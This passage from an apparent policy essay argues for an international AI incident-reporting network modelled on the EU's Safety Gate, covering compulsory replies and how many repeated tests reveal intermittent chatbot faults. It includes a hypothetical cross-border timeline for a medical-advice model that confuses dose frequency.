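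The American rail regulator copied the system and also put NASA in charge, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. Some left because they thought it was ineffective. Legal protection therefore seems to help only when the industry also sees some benefit in taking part. AI developers compete fiercely and may be no more willing to join than the railways were, so a network should not depend on voluntary notices for serious harm.

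Another objection is that the protection could shield a negligent company from the people it hurt. The law could protect the notice but not the facts behind it, so an injured user could still demand the conversation logs in court. Companies might then write less down, as some already do because they fear litigation. The law would need to require them to keep the logs, which would raise costs and create privacy problems.

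Too many notices would also be a problem. By one estimate, healthcare has up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. At that ratio, a network that expected 100 serious incidents a year could receive 30,000 reports of near misses. It would make sense to require notices for serious harm and the flowchart's most dangerous events, and to keep reports of other near misses voluntary, as The Future Society also recommends.

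Who receives the notices may matter as much as the deadline. National AI safety institutes have technical experts but no power to punish companies. The Future Society treats this as a weakness because it separates expertise from enforcement. But it could help the institutes receive candid early warnings, much as NASA's lack of authority over airlines helped NASA.

### Warnings that nobody answers

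In Safety Gate, a country that never searched for a product can still leave the alert unanswered. An AI network could require countries to answer every serious warning with "not searched", "searched and not found", "found and acted" or "found and took no action". A country that answered "not searched" would have to give a reason.

There are precedents for compulsory replies. When the World Health Organization asks a country to verify a suspected outbreak, the International Health Regulations require the country to at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. Safety Gate's new duty to report unsuccessful searches is a partial trial with no clear result so far. Applying the full set of replies to AI is an inference from these precedents.

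Compulsory replies are realistic only if the threshold for a warning stays high. If all 29 other countries had to answer each of Safety Gate's 4,671 alerts from 2025, that would mean about 135,000 replies, more than twenty times the number of follow-ups they sent. A network of the same size with 200 serious AI warnings a year would require about 5,800 replies, almost exactly the number of follow-ups Safety Gate's members sent in 2025.

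The most serious objection is that countries would tick "not found" after a token search. With AI, even an honest tester could easily miss a fault, because a model can give a different answer each time. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in fifty attempts, a tester who asks twenty times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A useful reply would include the questions, the number of attempts, the date and the version, so that another country could repeat the test. Repeating a search of toy shops is much harder.

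An AI incident network could not force a sovereign state to search, but it could publish how often each member replied. That would embarrass some governments and might drive others away.

### Where the comparison with products fails

A dangerous charger that has already been sold stays in its owner's home, but a provider that runs an AI model on its own computers can correct the model in every country on the same day. A warning that reaches the provider may therefore protect more people than one that reaches thirty inspectorates.

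Reports from companies may also matter more than reports from inspectors. Gomez and colleagues point out that for most types of incident the developer sees the danger first and has the least incentive to report it. Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting by companies reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole also saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

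Inspectors would still need to check whether a correction worked. Wei and Heim note that AI failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself than security flaws are. A provider also can't correct copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run themselves, so those copies are more like unsafe chargers that people already own.

A network could also reveal patterns that no single company can see. Every reporting duty in the survey of twenty jurisdictions requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and none requires anyone to combine reports from different providers. If three companies each knew of two patients with the same wrong dose, each might treat its two cases as isolated errors.

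The causes of AI harm are harder to establish than those of product harm, where a laboratory can show that a charger overheats. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but nobody can say how many would have shown them without the chatbot. There is also no single event to report. Because the harm is continuous and crosses borders by nature, the flowchart would always lead to "escalate". Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal rate for such harm and escalating when it rises, as banks do with fraud losses. That would require figures that developers mostly keep private.

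Details that help inspectors can also help attackers, as with unrepaired software flaws. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated organisation for sharing incidents, with anonymised reports and limits on who can read them. But anonymising a report removes the provider and version that another country needs to find the system. It would be better to give every member's regulator the name of the model, and the working prompt only to the provider and the few teams that test it. Safety Gate similarly keeps laboratory reports off its public pages.

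Sharing incident reports is hardest between rival states. Unlike Safety Gate's members, the United States and China have no common law, court or commission to settle a disagreement. Either might suspect that a warning was propaganda, or withhold one because it would reveal what its models can do. Compulsory replies and quarterly reports are unrealistic between them, but they could agree on a contact point, a short reporting form and regular tests of the line between them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis.

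Even friendly governments differ in how much risk they accept and how many experts they have. For this reason, some participants in The Future Society's meeting doubted that global standards were achievable. The organisation recommends systems that can exchange information without identical rules. One way to do this would be to set strict rules for a core group of countries with similar laws and run a looser warning channel for everyone else.

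### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose a company in Ireland provides a medical-advice model to a health app in Finland, a pharmacy chain in Portugal and an insurer in Canada. Each customer gives the service a different name. On day 0 an update makes the model confuse a daily dose with a single dose, so someone who takes a medicine four times a day is advised to take four times the right amount.

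On day 4 a Finnish hospital treats a child for an overdose and sends the conversation to the national authority. The provider blames the way the parent phrased the question. The authority needs until day 14 to gather the medical evidence for a formal decision, and a hearing takes another four weeks.

The left-hand column below applies Safety Gate's rules to a network of the three countries, counting four working days as six calendar days. This is hypothetical, because Safety Gate covers neither medical devices nor Canada. The right-hand column adds the four remedies, with 24 hours for the provider to identify its system, 72 hours for the provisional notice and five days for replies.

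| Day | Safety Gate's rules | Improved rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The hospital reports the overdose to the Finnish authority | The same report starts the deadline, and Finland asks the provider which model and services are involved |
| 5 | | The provider names the version and all three services |
| 7 | | Finland sends a confidential provisional notice |
| 9 | | Portugal puts the same question to the pharmacy's assistant 150 times and finds the fault |
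| 10 | | Canada replies "not searched" because it has no medical expert available |
| 11 | | Portugal tests the Canadian service at Canada's request and finds the fault there too |
| 12 | | Faced with results from abroad, the provider switches off dosing advice everywhere |
| 14 | Finland has its evidence and opens a hearing | Finland has its evidence, confirms the notice and opens a hearing |
| 42 | Finland orders its local app to stop giving doses | Finland decides on penalties and on when the advice may return |
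| 48 | Finland files an alert under the name of the Finnish app | |
| 54 | Portugal and Canada receive the alert | |
| 60 | Portugal reports that it searched for the Finnish app and did not find it, and Canada has sent nothing | |

By day 60 under Safety Gate's rules, the dangerous advice has been available for 42 days in Finland and 60 days each in Portugal and Canada, a total of 162 country-days. Under the improved rules, the total is 36. Portugal's reply in the left-hand column is true but useless, because its inspectors searched for the wrong name.

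The early notice and the model's name would each have achieved little alone. If the early notice had named only the Finnish app, Portugal would still have found nothing, and the provider would have faced only one complaint. If the alert had named the model but arrived on day 54, the same five days of tests would have ended on day 59 and saved only two country-days by day 60.

Using the flowchart by Gomez and colleagues would also have required the name. One child's overdose might not reach level 4 on the severity scale, so the decision would depend on whether the fault could spread across borders. Finland could determine that only after the provider named the other services on day 5.

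The result depends most on what the provider does. If it had accepted the complaint on day 5 and corrected the model that day, the total would have been 15 country-days under either set of rules, and the network would only have had to check the correction. If it had still refused on day 12, Portugal and Canada would each have needed their own legal grounds to stop the service, and a Canadian court would not have had to follow a Finnish decision.

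The early notice could also have been wrong. If the parent had typed the wrong weight, Portugal's tests would have found nothing and Finland would have withdrawn the notice by day 14. The provider would have lost some staff time but no customers, because the notice was confidential.

If the danger is real, that confidentiality puts patients at risk. From day 7 to day 12, three governments know that the model may be recommending overdoses, while patients keep following its advice. The rules would need to let any member warn the public at once when lives are at risk, even though a public false alarm would harm the provider far more than a confidential one.
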